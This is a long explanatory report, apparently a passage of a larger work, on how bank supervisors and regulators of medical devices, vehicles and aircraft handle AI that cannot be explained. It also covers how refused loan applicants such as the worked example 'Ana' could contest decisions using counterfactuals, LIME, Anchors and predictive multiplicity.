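This proposal is sensible but narrower than it might seem. The waiver is only for models whose "explainability gap is limited", so the most opaque ones wouldn't qualify. "Unambiguously" is also a hard standard to meet. In the simulation of lending to European companies, the neural network that earned the most was among the worst at ranking firms by risk, so whether it got a waiver could depend on which measure the supervisor used. Supervisors would have to choose the measure before they saw the results.

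### How an output floor works

Banks also use models to calculate how much capital they need, meaning money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors are at risk. A model that underestimates risk lets a bank hold too little. In 2001, the Basel Committee, which writes the international standards for banks, was preparing to let banks use their own models for this. It objected to any "black box" that a bank's staff didn't understand well. Some supervisors have since become less strict. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate how much capital it needs for credit risk.

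They would allow limited use of opaque models here. Supervisors could restrict these models to certain kinds of risk and lending, or apply a stricter output floor, which is a lower limit on the result a bank may take from its own model.

Regulators multiply each loan by a risk weight and add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets. Under the current international rules, known as Basel III, the figure that counts is

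risk-weighted assets = the larger of (the model's figure) and (72.5% × the figure from the regulators' standard weights)

Suppose Ana's bank has lent €100 million to consumers. The standard risk weight is 75%, which gives €75 million of risk-weighted assets. The bank's model estimates a weight of 40%, which gives €40 million. The floor is 72.5% of the standard €75 million, so the bank must use about €54.4 million instead of its own €40 million. Many countries are still phasing in the 72.5%. The last column assumes the bank needs capital worth 8% of its risk-weighted assets, and the last row shows an invented 90% floor for opaque models.

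| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | €75.0 million | €6.00 million |
| Bank's model, no floor | €40.0 million | €3.20 million |
| Bank's model, 72.5% floor | €54.4 million | €4.35 million |
| Opaque model, 90% floor | €67.5 million | €5.40 million |

(In reality, the floor applies to the bank's total across all its business rather than to one group of loans.)

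An overoptimistic model can reduce the bank's capital by at most €1.65 million compared with the standard weights under the ordinary floor, and by at most €0.6 million under the stricter one. This limit works even if nobody understands the model. But it applies equally to good and bad models, so a bank whose 40% estimate is accurate gains little from that accuracy.

For this purpose, a safeguard can replace an explanation, because the supervisor is worried only that the model underestimates risk, and can limit the effect of that error in advance. Ana, however, thinks the model may have overestimated her risk, and an output floor does not address that.

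### International, Canadian and British positions

*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) is a consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. It contains 12 voluntary practices. In one, the FSB advises firms to adopt more explainable AI where appropriate and feasible, or else to consider compensating controls such as extra testing, stricter limits on use, and comparison with other models.

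The FSB regards explainability as a means to other ends, including accountability and compliance with the law. It therefore accepts less explainability in some fraud detection, where an opaque model may predict much better, than in lending or insurance, where decisions can greatly affect customers. If controls can't reduce the risk to a level the firm accepts, the FSB says the firm should consider a more explainable model or one without AI, "even if performance is inferior". This is hard to reconcile with the view that good test results make explanations unnecessary.

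One of the FSB's examples is a retail lender much like Ana's bank. Its new model performs somewhat better than the old one but uses hundreds of features in complicated combinations. The lender asks its consumer compliance experts to look for signs of discrimination, and they remove some features correlated with protected characteristics. The lender also sets higher performance standards, monitors the model closely, adds post hoc explanations, and keeps the old model running for comparison. These are good precautions, but the example doesn't cover what the lender should tell applicants it refuses. Elsewhere, though, the FSB suggests that firms may inform customers of any right they have to an explanation or to challenge a decision.

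Testing can also favour the simpler model, as it did at one large international bank. The bank expected a machine learning model to improve on the one its trading business already used, but the new model didn't consistently do better in tests. Its training data also weren't representative of the data it would meet in use, and its complexity made it harder to assess, so the bank kept the old model.

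*Response to Consultation*, from the Spanish outsourcing association AEPROSER, raises a problem that better performance wouldn't solve. A bank's system may work well and comply with the rules, but the bank may be unable to reconstruct how it reached a decision that a customer disputes, or who was responsible for it. The association suggests adding a case study of a disputed decision, such as a refusal of credit. This would be useful, since a bank can investigate such a complaint only if it has kept the data and the version of the model it used.

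Canada has moved towards more explanation. *Guideline E-23*, from the country's financial supervisor, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI and machine learning as well as older kinds of model. Respondents to the draft asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added it throughout a model's life cycle. Under the draft, validators were already expected to check that the people concerned could understand a model. According to Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release updates for capital adequacy model risk management*, the final guideline doesn't prohibit any type of model. Opaque models are therefore still possible, but their owners will have to address explainability from development onwards.

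The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued its principles in 2023. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that it defines explainability as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, and that it treats a lack of explainability as one source of model complexity. Complexity is a reason for closer scrutiny. Users must also learn a model's merits and limitations. Many firms seem to fall short of this. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied the models.

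*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), a study based on interviews with twenty finance professionals, describes a trilemma inside firms between explainability, accuracy and compliance. It also reports that practical demands, such as the need for fast answers, can favour opaque models. Twenty interviews can show what people in the industry weigh up, but not how common each view is. The study also focuses on staff who use AI systems and have to defend the results, so it can't show what refused applicants need.

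### Whether this amounts to replacement

None of these supervisors has adopted the replacement claim. The US agencies now accept benchmarking as a possible alternative to evaluating theory, and the FSB accepts compensating controls where explanations fall short. Canada has added guidance on explainability, and the UK treats a lack of explainability as a reason for more scrutiny. These positions support the priority claim better, since a bank that understands a model still has to show that it performs well.

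Even if supervisors moved entirely from explanation to performance, that would show less than it seems to about whether performance requirements can replace explainability, because a bank can be sound and still treat applicants badly. Ana's 0.20 is her chance of repaying, so about 200 of every 1,000 people with that score would have repaid. Refusing them costs the bank some interest, but they can't default on loans they never received, and they don't appear in its back-tests. A supervisor who looked only at solvency could be satisfied with this model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find that existing guidelines on models don't explicitly cover a bank's responsibility to the customers affected, and they think the guidelines should, partly because of the risk to the bank's reputation.

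Even if a supervisor waived its explainability standard, an American bank would still have to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and a European bank would still have to explain its credit assessment when a consumer asks. The bank would need software to find those reasons, and that software can be wrong too. Under SR 26-2, a model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't. SHAP turns data into numerical estimates, so there is a good argument that it is itself a model when a bank uses it to write refusal letters. If so, the bank's validators should test the reasons the bank sends Ana as carefully as they test her score.

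## How are medical devices, vehicles and aircraft approved when their AI cannot be explained?

Regulators of medical devices, vehicles and aircraft approve opaque AI mainly on evidence that it works safely, and none of them requires the maker to explain every output. Unlike bank supervisors, they exist to protect the people a faulty product would injure. Their approach might also work for lending, but they still use explanations for some purposes. They also usually learn when a product has failed, whereas Ana's bank never learns which of its refusals were mistakes.

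### How the FDA clears a medical device

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, 1,376 of the 1,430 devices on the FDA's public AI list took this route. A device with nothing comparable on the market goes through De Novo classification, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval.

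The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) accepts that an AI device can be equivalent to an older device without AI if both have the same intended use and the AI doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Manufacturers don't have to show that the two devices reach their results in the same way, so opacity doesn't prevent clearance.

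Suppose a company wants to sell software that finds nodules in lung scans. The draft guidance recommends that the company set its test plan and pass mark in advance, keep the test scans away from the developers, and compare the pass mark with the lower end of the margin of error rather than with the average. If the pass mark is 85%, software that finds 360 of 400 nodules passes because the lower end is about 87%. Software that finds 90 of 100 has the same average but fails, because the lower end is about 83%. The guidance also recommends breaking down the results by sex, age, race, hospital and brand of scanner.

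For software that assists a doctor, the FDA also looks at how well the two perform together. In a reader study, radiologists interpret the same kind of scans with and without the software.

Explanation plays a smaller part. The company should describe its model in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent one, but Ana's bank could describe its model's design that fully without anybody understanding why it gave her 0.20. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles agreed with the Canadian and British regulators, asks makers to communicate a device's logic only "when available". Makers don't have to add explanation tools, but the draft guidance also warns that badly designed ones can "significantly mislead users", and recommends testing them on the people who will use them. This is a sensible response to the evidence on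 SHAP and saliency maps.

These are recommendations in a draft that the FDA has not finalised. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made finishing it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year. Devices already on the market often have little evidence behind them. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a study of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. For almost a quarter of them, the public summary stated that the maker had done no clinical study. Regulators that accept good performance in place of an explanation should at least require makers to demonstrate it.

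### Changes after clearance

A maker normally needs a new application before significantly changing a device, which is awkward for models that improve with retraining. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets the maker describe in its original application which changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the maker can then make those changes without a new application for each one.

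The lung software company could agree with the FDA that it may retrain its model on scans from new machines, provided each new version still passes the 85% test on fresh data.

Monitoring is less strict. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but the FDA generally doesn't require a plan to monitor the performance of a device cleared through 510(k), though it probably should. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system found more cancers than the first human reader in tests on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. When the researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, they found a distribution shift and had to reset the threshold at which it flagged a scan.

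Generative AI is harder to test because one system can answer an unlimited range of questions. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in August. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the approach under discussion as "competency-based", a term also used in training doctors.

### Software that a doctor can check

One part of US device law gives explanation a much bigger role. Since 2016, software that advises doctors has fallen outside the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions: it doesn't analyse images or signals, it works with ordinary medical information, it supports a doctor's judgement rather than replacing it, and it lets the doctor independently review the basis for its recommendations.

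In guidance from January 2026, the FDA gives contrasting examples of software. It doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for the software on the left, as long as it meets the other conditions.

| No enforcement | Still a regulated device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Makes the same kind of prediction for the next 24 hours |
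| Drafts a report from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Suggests a treatment plan for cognitive impairment from the diagnosis, age and other illnesses | Also analyses a brain scan |

The 24-hour prediction fails because a doctor in a hurry has no time to review its basis and is more likely to follow it without question. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA moved time-criticality from the third condition to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and still hasn't clarified which decisions count as time-critical.

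The FDA recommends that software meet the fourth condition by providing a plain-language account of its method, data and validation results, together with facts about the patient, such as any missing inputs. It adds that understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient will help doctors. The FDA does not accept complexity or trade secrets as reasons to leave out the background. But much of this information is about performance, and the summary of the method can apparently just name the AI techniques involved. A doctor who knows only the technique and its error rate can't really check a recommendation.

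Explanation and official testing are therefore partly interchangeable here. If a doctor can check the software, the maker may avoid FDA review. Otherwise, the maker has to prove to the FDA that the software works. Lawmakers could offer Ana's bank a similar choice between using a readable scorecard and getting outside approval for its opaque model. The weakness of this approach is that people who can review a recommendation may still miss its mistakes, as most of the experiments on explanations found. A forecast of heart trouble is also as hard to verify on the spot as a forecast of repayment.

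The choice also exists only for software that advises professionals. Software that makes recommendations to patients counts as a device no matter how well it explains those recommendations.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that medicine can safely use a model nobody can explain is a randomised trial in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues published its main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. About 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, the usual practice, or by radiologists with help from AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the software as a convolutional neural network, a kind of model that learns patterns directly from pixels. The software sent low- and medium-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and gave them decision support.

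The researchers checked for harm before looking for benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, among the first 80,033 women, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises later results, in which the detection rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 and radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

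A high detection rate doesn't show how many cancers the readers missed. For that, the researchers had to wait and count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, is

cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

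Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the readers correctly identified, was 80.5% with AI (6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55)), compared with a published 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the readers correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Because the researchers assigned women to the two groups at random, they could attribute the difference to the AI without knowing how it worked. They also measured what the radiologists and the software achieved together, which an accuracy figure for the software alone would not have shown. The results support using this product with a radiologist looking at every scan. But they come from one country, and the 12% drop in interval cancers was not statistically significant. Some of the extra cancers found might never have harmed the women. Even so, a health service that refused to use the software until somebody could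 explain it would probably miss cancers it could have found.

### Automated vehicles and the safety case

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules come in two parallel texts. The first is a UN Regulation for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. It is number 185 and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The second is a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries like the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. It takes effect only through each country's own rules, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

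Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a draft that requires a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". A driving test could not settle this, because US drivers have about 1.1 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a maker would need some 275 million miles without a death to show that its system is no worse. The UN texts therefore rely more on a safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests, as the GlobalAutoRegs record of a session in March shows.

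A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The maker starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until it can support each with tests, calculations or records. For example, a company that wants to run driverless taxis in a city centre might include the narrower claim that a taxi won't hit someone who steps out from between parked cars 10 metres ahead.

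| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The taxi passes parked cars at no more than 30 km/h | A speed limit in ordinary, readable code; logs from road tests |
| It detects the person and starts to brake within 0.5 seconds | Track tests with dummies of different sizes, by day, at night and in rain; thousands of simulated cases |
| It loses 7 metres per second of speed in each second of braking | Brake tests, including on wet roads |
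| The simulator is realistic enough to count | The same manoeuvres in the simulator and on the track, with a comparison of the results |
| If a camera fails, the taxi slows down and stops | Tests in which engineers disconnect cameras |

At 30 km/h, the taxi travels 8.33 metres per second. It covers 4.17 metres before it starts to brake and 4.96 metres while braking (8.33² ÷ (2 × 7)), so it stops after about 9.1 metres and the claim holds. If detection took 0.7 seconds, the taxi would need 10.8 metres and would hit the person. An inspector can see how much the claim depends on the half-second detection time and ask for more tests of it.

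In a safety case for a self-driving taxi, the network that detects people can stay opaque, but the company has to show how quickly and reliably it detects them. Anyone who understands the arithmetic can follow the rest of the argument. The safety case therefore explains why the company believes the taxi is safe, but not why the network classified a particular shadow as a child.

The UN texts require several kinds of evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a draft guide to the rules, lists virtual, track and real-world tests, and UN News (2026) adds that test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility criteria. After deployment, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report certain occurrences. *ADS* covers these duties in more detail.

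People can also use a safety case to convince themselves that a system is safe. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An independent review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the writers of the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger. They had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. The people who assess a safety case therefore need the independence and standing that bank supervisors want for effective challenge.

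Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a similar approach. The government can authorise a vehicle only if it is satisfied that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The principles that define "safely" must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Law Commissions, whose report shaped the act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case and an assessment of how the system affects different groups of people. A company is responsible for each authorised vehicle for as long as the vehicle is in use, and commits an offence if it withholds safety information from the authorities or gives them false safety information. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

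### Recorded data after a crash

Britain's act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to make vehicles safer rather than to assign blame. Their investigations depend on recordings. Since 2021, an earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping has required cars to record when the system is switched on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre.

Investigators can explain an opaque system's mistake well if it recorded enough data. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found from the car's data that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and after each switch it predicted her path without using her previous movements. Uber's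 engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. The operator, who was supposed to be watching the road, was looking at a phone.

Investigators learned this from the recorded output of each stage, without having to examine the inside of the neural network. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has fewer readable stages. Investigators who have the same version of the model can still rerun it on the recorded images with one thing changed, such as the bicycle removed, much as a bank can rerun Ana's application without the missed payment.

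### Why aviation can't rely on tests alone

Of the three sectors, aviation has the strictest safety targets, and its regulators ask for the most explanation. For large passenger aircraft, a failure that would probably kill everyone on board must be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testing for that rate would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying non-stop.

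Aviation regulators have therefore always looked at how engineers design a system as well as how it performs. For conventional software, developers trace every piece of code back to a written requirement. They can't do this for a neural network, because no written requirement determines whether one of its parameters should be 0.0173 or 0.0174.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a substitute called learning assurance. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA expects an applicant to define the exact conditions in which the system will operate, such as the range of runways, heights and weather. The applicant then shows that the training and test data cover those conditions, and that the model performs well on data not used to train it and under small disturbances. The applicant traces requirements to data and tests instead of to lines of code.

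EASA keeps explainability as a separate requirement and divides it by audience. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need enough information to understand the system's behaviour during development or after an incident. Pilots and air traffic controllers need understandable, relevant information about how the system reached its result, when they can use it. A SHAP chart, which shows how much each input contributed to a result, would hinder a pilot with four seconds to act. The amount of explanation needed also depends on how tasks are divided between the system and the crew, so a tool that only supplies information needs less than one that shares decisions with them.

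EASA also accepts that engineers may never be able to explain an AI system well enough. In that case, the applicant has to reduce the remaining risk in other ways, for example with an independent monitor. Suppose a camera system guides an aircraft to the runway, and a monitor compares the camera system's position estimate with satellite navigation and disconnects the camera system if the two disagree. If each system fails in 1 of every 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can test for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 hours but not 1 in 10 billion, so the argument depends on independence, which they have to establish by understanding the design.

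In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications based on this work. The US Federal Aviation Administration is at an earlier stage, and its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan rather than a set of rules. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. Engineers can test and approve a fixed version much as they do other software, but a system that changes in flight would need ongoing assurance. The agency wants to start with low-risk uses and move gradually to riskier ones as it gains experience. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility should stay with the people who design and operate it.

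### The outcomes that refusals hide

All these regulators can learn from failures because failures usually become visible. A missed cancer causes symptoms, and if a radiologist raises a false alarm, further tests show that the woman is healthy. Crashes leave wreckage and recordings. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Flight recorders showed that conventional software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. The crashes made it clear that approving the aircraft had been a disastrous mistake, and regulators around the world grounded it.

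Ana's bank can see which of its loans went bad, but not which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications, approves 6,000 and gets its money back from 5,700 of those borrowers. It would like to know what share of all good borrowers it approved, which is the equivalent of the Swedish trial's sensitivity:

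good borrowers approved ÷ (good borrowers approved + good borrowers refused)

The first number is 5,700. The second could be anything from 0 to 4,000, because nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. The share is therefore between 59% and 100%. The trial could report 80.5% because the missed cancers were eventually found, but no amount of additional data on approved borrowers would let the bank calculate its exact share.

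To estimate what share of refused applicants would repay, the bank could lend to 400 people chosen at random from the 4,000 it would otherwise refuse. If 120 of them repay, about 30% of refused applicants are good borrowers, give or take 4.5 percentage points. That is roughly 1,200 of the 4,000, so the model approves about 5,700 of 6,900 good borrowers, or 83%. If each default costs €600, the bank loses €168,000 on the other 280 loans, less any interest it earns on the 120 that are repaid. A regulator that wanted to approve credit models the way medical devices are approved could reasonably require such experiments, perhaps with small loans, since a loan that someone can't repay also harms the borrower.

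Cheaper methods give weaker evidence. Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit agency may know whether they repaid, but they may differ from applicants who found no other lender. In 2017, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proposed using differences in leniency between human decision-makers. If one loan officer approves 90% of applicants and another approves 60% of a similar group, the lenient officer's records contain outcomes for many people whom the strict officer would have refused. A bank can test a strict model on those records. The method needs lenient officers, so it stops working once a single model makes all the decisions.

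Even with perfect data, the analogy with product safety would be incomplete. Patients, doctors and regulators all want to find dangerous cancers, and nobody benefits from a crash, but a bank and its applicants want different things. If a default costs the bank €600 and a good loan earns it €100, it will want to refuse anyone whose chance of repaying is below about 86%, including many people who would have repaid. Those refusals harm Ana, so the bank's measure of a good model isn't neutral between her and the bank. Testing can't settle how many good borrowers a bank may turn away to avoid one default, so a regulator would have to decide.

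## Can a person contest a decision knowing only that the system is reliable?

A person who knows only that a system is reliable has almost no grounds to contest its decision, because the same fact applies to everyone else it refused. Suppose a bank's system refuses Ana's application, and an independent tester has certified that the system decides correctly 95% of the time. Over 100,000 applications, it makes about 5,000 mistakes, and Ana can't tell from the certificate whether her refusal is one of them.

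Her own chance of having been wrongly refused may also differ from 5%. If the bank refused 10,000 of the 100,000 applicants, and 3,000 of the 5,000 mistakes were refusals, then 30% of the refusals were wrong. That would be a good reason for a regulator to investigate. But all 10,000 refused applicants could cite the same 30%, and the bank couldn't use it to work out which 3,000 should have had a loan.

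### Who has to prove what

Huang and Grote separate three things that people often run together when they discuss explanations.

| | Justification | Recourse | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Should the bank use this model at all? | How can Ana get a better decision next time? | Should the bank revoke this refusal? |
| Who has to prove something | The developers and the bank, who must show that the model is reliable | Nobody, because Ana accepts that the refusal was right | Ana, who must find the error |
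| Relationship | Experts produce the evidence and the public relies on it | Cooperative | Adversarial, since the bank may prefer that she finds nothing |

The certificate meets the bank's burden of proof but doesn't help Ana meet hers. It may even make hers harder to meet, since a good track record is a reason to think the refusal was right. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model that is 95% accurate predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. To contest this, he has to argue that he is among the 5% of cases the model gets wrong. He learns that the model would have put him at lower risk if he weren't vegan. That pattern is normally sensible, because vegan diets often contain little iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so he can argue that the pattern doesn't apply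 to him.

Few people know enough about iron and anaemia to make this argument. It is also weaker than it looks, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so Yaojun may have found a flaw in how the model reached a correct prediction.

How much evidence a person needs depends on whether they want the institution to review a decision or reverse it. Huang and Grote call the standard of evidence for a review the triggering standard, and the one for a reversal the overturn standard. They call a decision contestable if the person has enough information to meet the triggering standard.

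### Which counterfactual should the bank send?

Many counterfactual explanations are true of the same refusal, and most of them are useless for contesting it, although they seem well suited to a challenge because each is about one person and anyone can understand it.

Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank tells her that it would have approved a debt-to-income ratio below 40%, and she knows that hers is 30% (both figures are invented), she will realise that something is wrong. If it tells her that it would have approved a smaller mortgage, which is equally true, she will learn nothing about the error. The bank could avoid the problem by showing her the record and asking whether it is correct.

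Discrimination is harder to find this way. Suppose an employer's model would have accepted Kenji if he had one more year of experience, and would also have accepted him if he were white. Software that looks for the smallest change might report only the year of experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should also be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, since nobody can say objectively which change is smaller. The employer would also have to test combinations of changes. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With n yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check: three for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

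An institution that chooses which counterfactual to send can also choose one that hides its mistakes. Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this explanation hacking. Counterfactuals that help with recourse are especially useful for this because they direct the applicant's attention to what she should change about herself.

### Two ways for a refusal to be wrong

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what evidence should lead a bank, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. They first define a correct decision.

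A decision is normatively correct if it fits what the bank wants to know but can't observe. Ana's bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so approving her is normatively correct if she will repay. (The word "normative" refers to the bank's own aim here, and doesn't imply that the aim is a good one.)

A decision is epistemically correct if it follows from the true probability, given the applicant's features. If p(x) is the share of people with Ana's true features x who repay, and τ is the pass mark, the bank should approve her when

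p(x) > τ

The bank doesn't know p or, for certain, x. It has a model's estimate of the probability, p̂, and a record of her features, x̃, which may contain mistakes. So it actually approves her when

p̂(x̃) > τ

Suppose the pass mark is 0.50 and 20% of people with Ana's true features repay. Refusing her is then epistemically correct, even if she would have repaid. If 62% of such people repay, refusing her is epistemically wrong, even if she would later have lost her job and defaulted.

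These definitions use the bank's pass mark, whether or not it is justified. Ana could also object that 0.50 is too strict, or that the bank should not use one of her features. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can contest decisions on such ethical grounds, but deliberately leave these out of their analysis.

### Why a strange explanation doesn't overturn a refusal

Legal scholars often suggest that people can find errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three kinds of explanation in this way. One is Anchors, a method that looks for a few facts about an applicant that are enough to determine the model's decision, whatever the applicant's other details.

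| Method | Common-sense rule | Explanation that conflicts with it | What the conflict proves, if the rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Very similar people should get the same decision | Ana would have got the loan if she had asked for slightly more | The model decides wrongly about Ana or someone similar |
| LIME | Asking for more money shouldn't improve her chances | The amount she asked for has a positive effect | The model's probability is wrong for Ana or someone similar |
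| Anchors | Large savings are a sufficient reason to approve a long loan | A long loan and a low bank balance are sufficient for refusal | The model decides wrongly about Ana or someone similar |

The proof for LIME also requires its simple formula to fit the model closely, and the proof for Anchors requires both rules to apply to enough people. In all three cases, the error may be in someone else's decision. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "somewhere contestable" if the model decides wrongly about at least one person with similar features. They call a model "somewhere inaccurate" if it merely gets such a person's probability wrong, which is true of almost every model.

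They prove the point with an example in which a number x, between 0 and 1, measures an applicant's finances and equals the applicant's true chance of repaying. The bank's model calculates 2x when x is below 0.50 and 2 − 2x otherwise.

An applicant with x = 0.20 gets 0.40 and is refused by the bank, while one with x = 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. Their true chances are 0.20 and 0.26, and the bank should have refused them both. She could reasonably complain that the bank approved someone almost identical, but her counterfactual has revealed an error in his favour.

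LIME can mislead in a similar way. An applicant with x = 0.60 gets a score of 2 − 1.20 = 0.80, and LIME accurately shows that better finances would lower it. That relationship is absurd and the score is too high, but the bank is still right to approve someone whose true chance is 0.60.

Freiesleben and colleagues also found a conflict in real German credit data. Their model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382, and LIME's explanation also indicated that a larger amount helped. This result is less damning than it looks because the model was poor. It was right 68% of the time, on data in which 70% of borrowers were good risks, so a bank that approved everyone would have been right slightly more often. Ordinary testing should have ruled the model out before it was used on applicants.

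The common-sense rules can be wrong too. A lender may rightly treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and people with extremely high incomes may have less regular earnings.

The proofs show that such explanations can't meet the overturn standard by themselves, but they can still help a person challenge a decision. If Ana learned that asking for slightly more money would have got her the loan, a reasonable bank would look at her case again, which is all the triggering standard requires.

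### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. One is predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models give different decisions about the same person. Suppose the bank trains its model 100 times, varying only choices that make no real difference to accuracy, such as the random numbers that start the process. Seventy of the models refuse Ana and 30 approve her.

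Only one of the two decisions can be epistemically correct. If the bank should approve Ana, 70 of the models are wrong, and if it should refuse her, 30 are wrong. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 0.30 chance of being wrong. On their assumptions, Ana can therefore argue that the chance of an epistemically wrong refusal is at least 0.30.

The argument assumes that the bank's data about Ana are true, that the 100 models are a random sample of those the bank might have ended up with, and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the one it uses. The last assumption would be false if, for example, the bank chose its model because it performed better on data from a recession.

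The 0.30 is the chance that a randomly picked model errs, before anyone knows what it decided. Applying that figure to Ana's refusal requires a further assumption. The refusal is wrong only if approval was correct, and the proof doesn't establish how likely that is. If the 30% of models that favor approval have a 30% chance of being right, the chance that the refusal is wrong is 0.30. If the majority is nearly always right in such cases, it could be 0.05. The bank could get some evidence by finding past borrowers on whom its models split 30 to 70 and checking how many repaid, though it would have had to lend to enough of them.

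Even if the 0.30 figure is correct, the refusal is more likely right than wrong. The figure is therefore a strong reason for a loan officer to review Ana's case, but there is little reason to give her the loan automatically.

Tiny differences between models may change the decision for an applicant who scores 0.49, just below the pass mark. Ana scored 0.20, so the 30 models that approve her must score her more than 0.30 higher than the bank's model does. This wide spread suggests that the data contain little reliable information about people like her. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) summarises research which found that disagreement between models is especially high near the pass mark and disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

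Disagreement among similarly accurate models isn't always severe, however. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia, where the RisCanvi system has estimated the risk of reoffending since 2009. They built many similarly accurate models and found that these agreed about individuals much more often than in the mathematical worst case. All of their models were short scorecards with whole-number points, so opaque models might disagree more.

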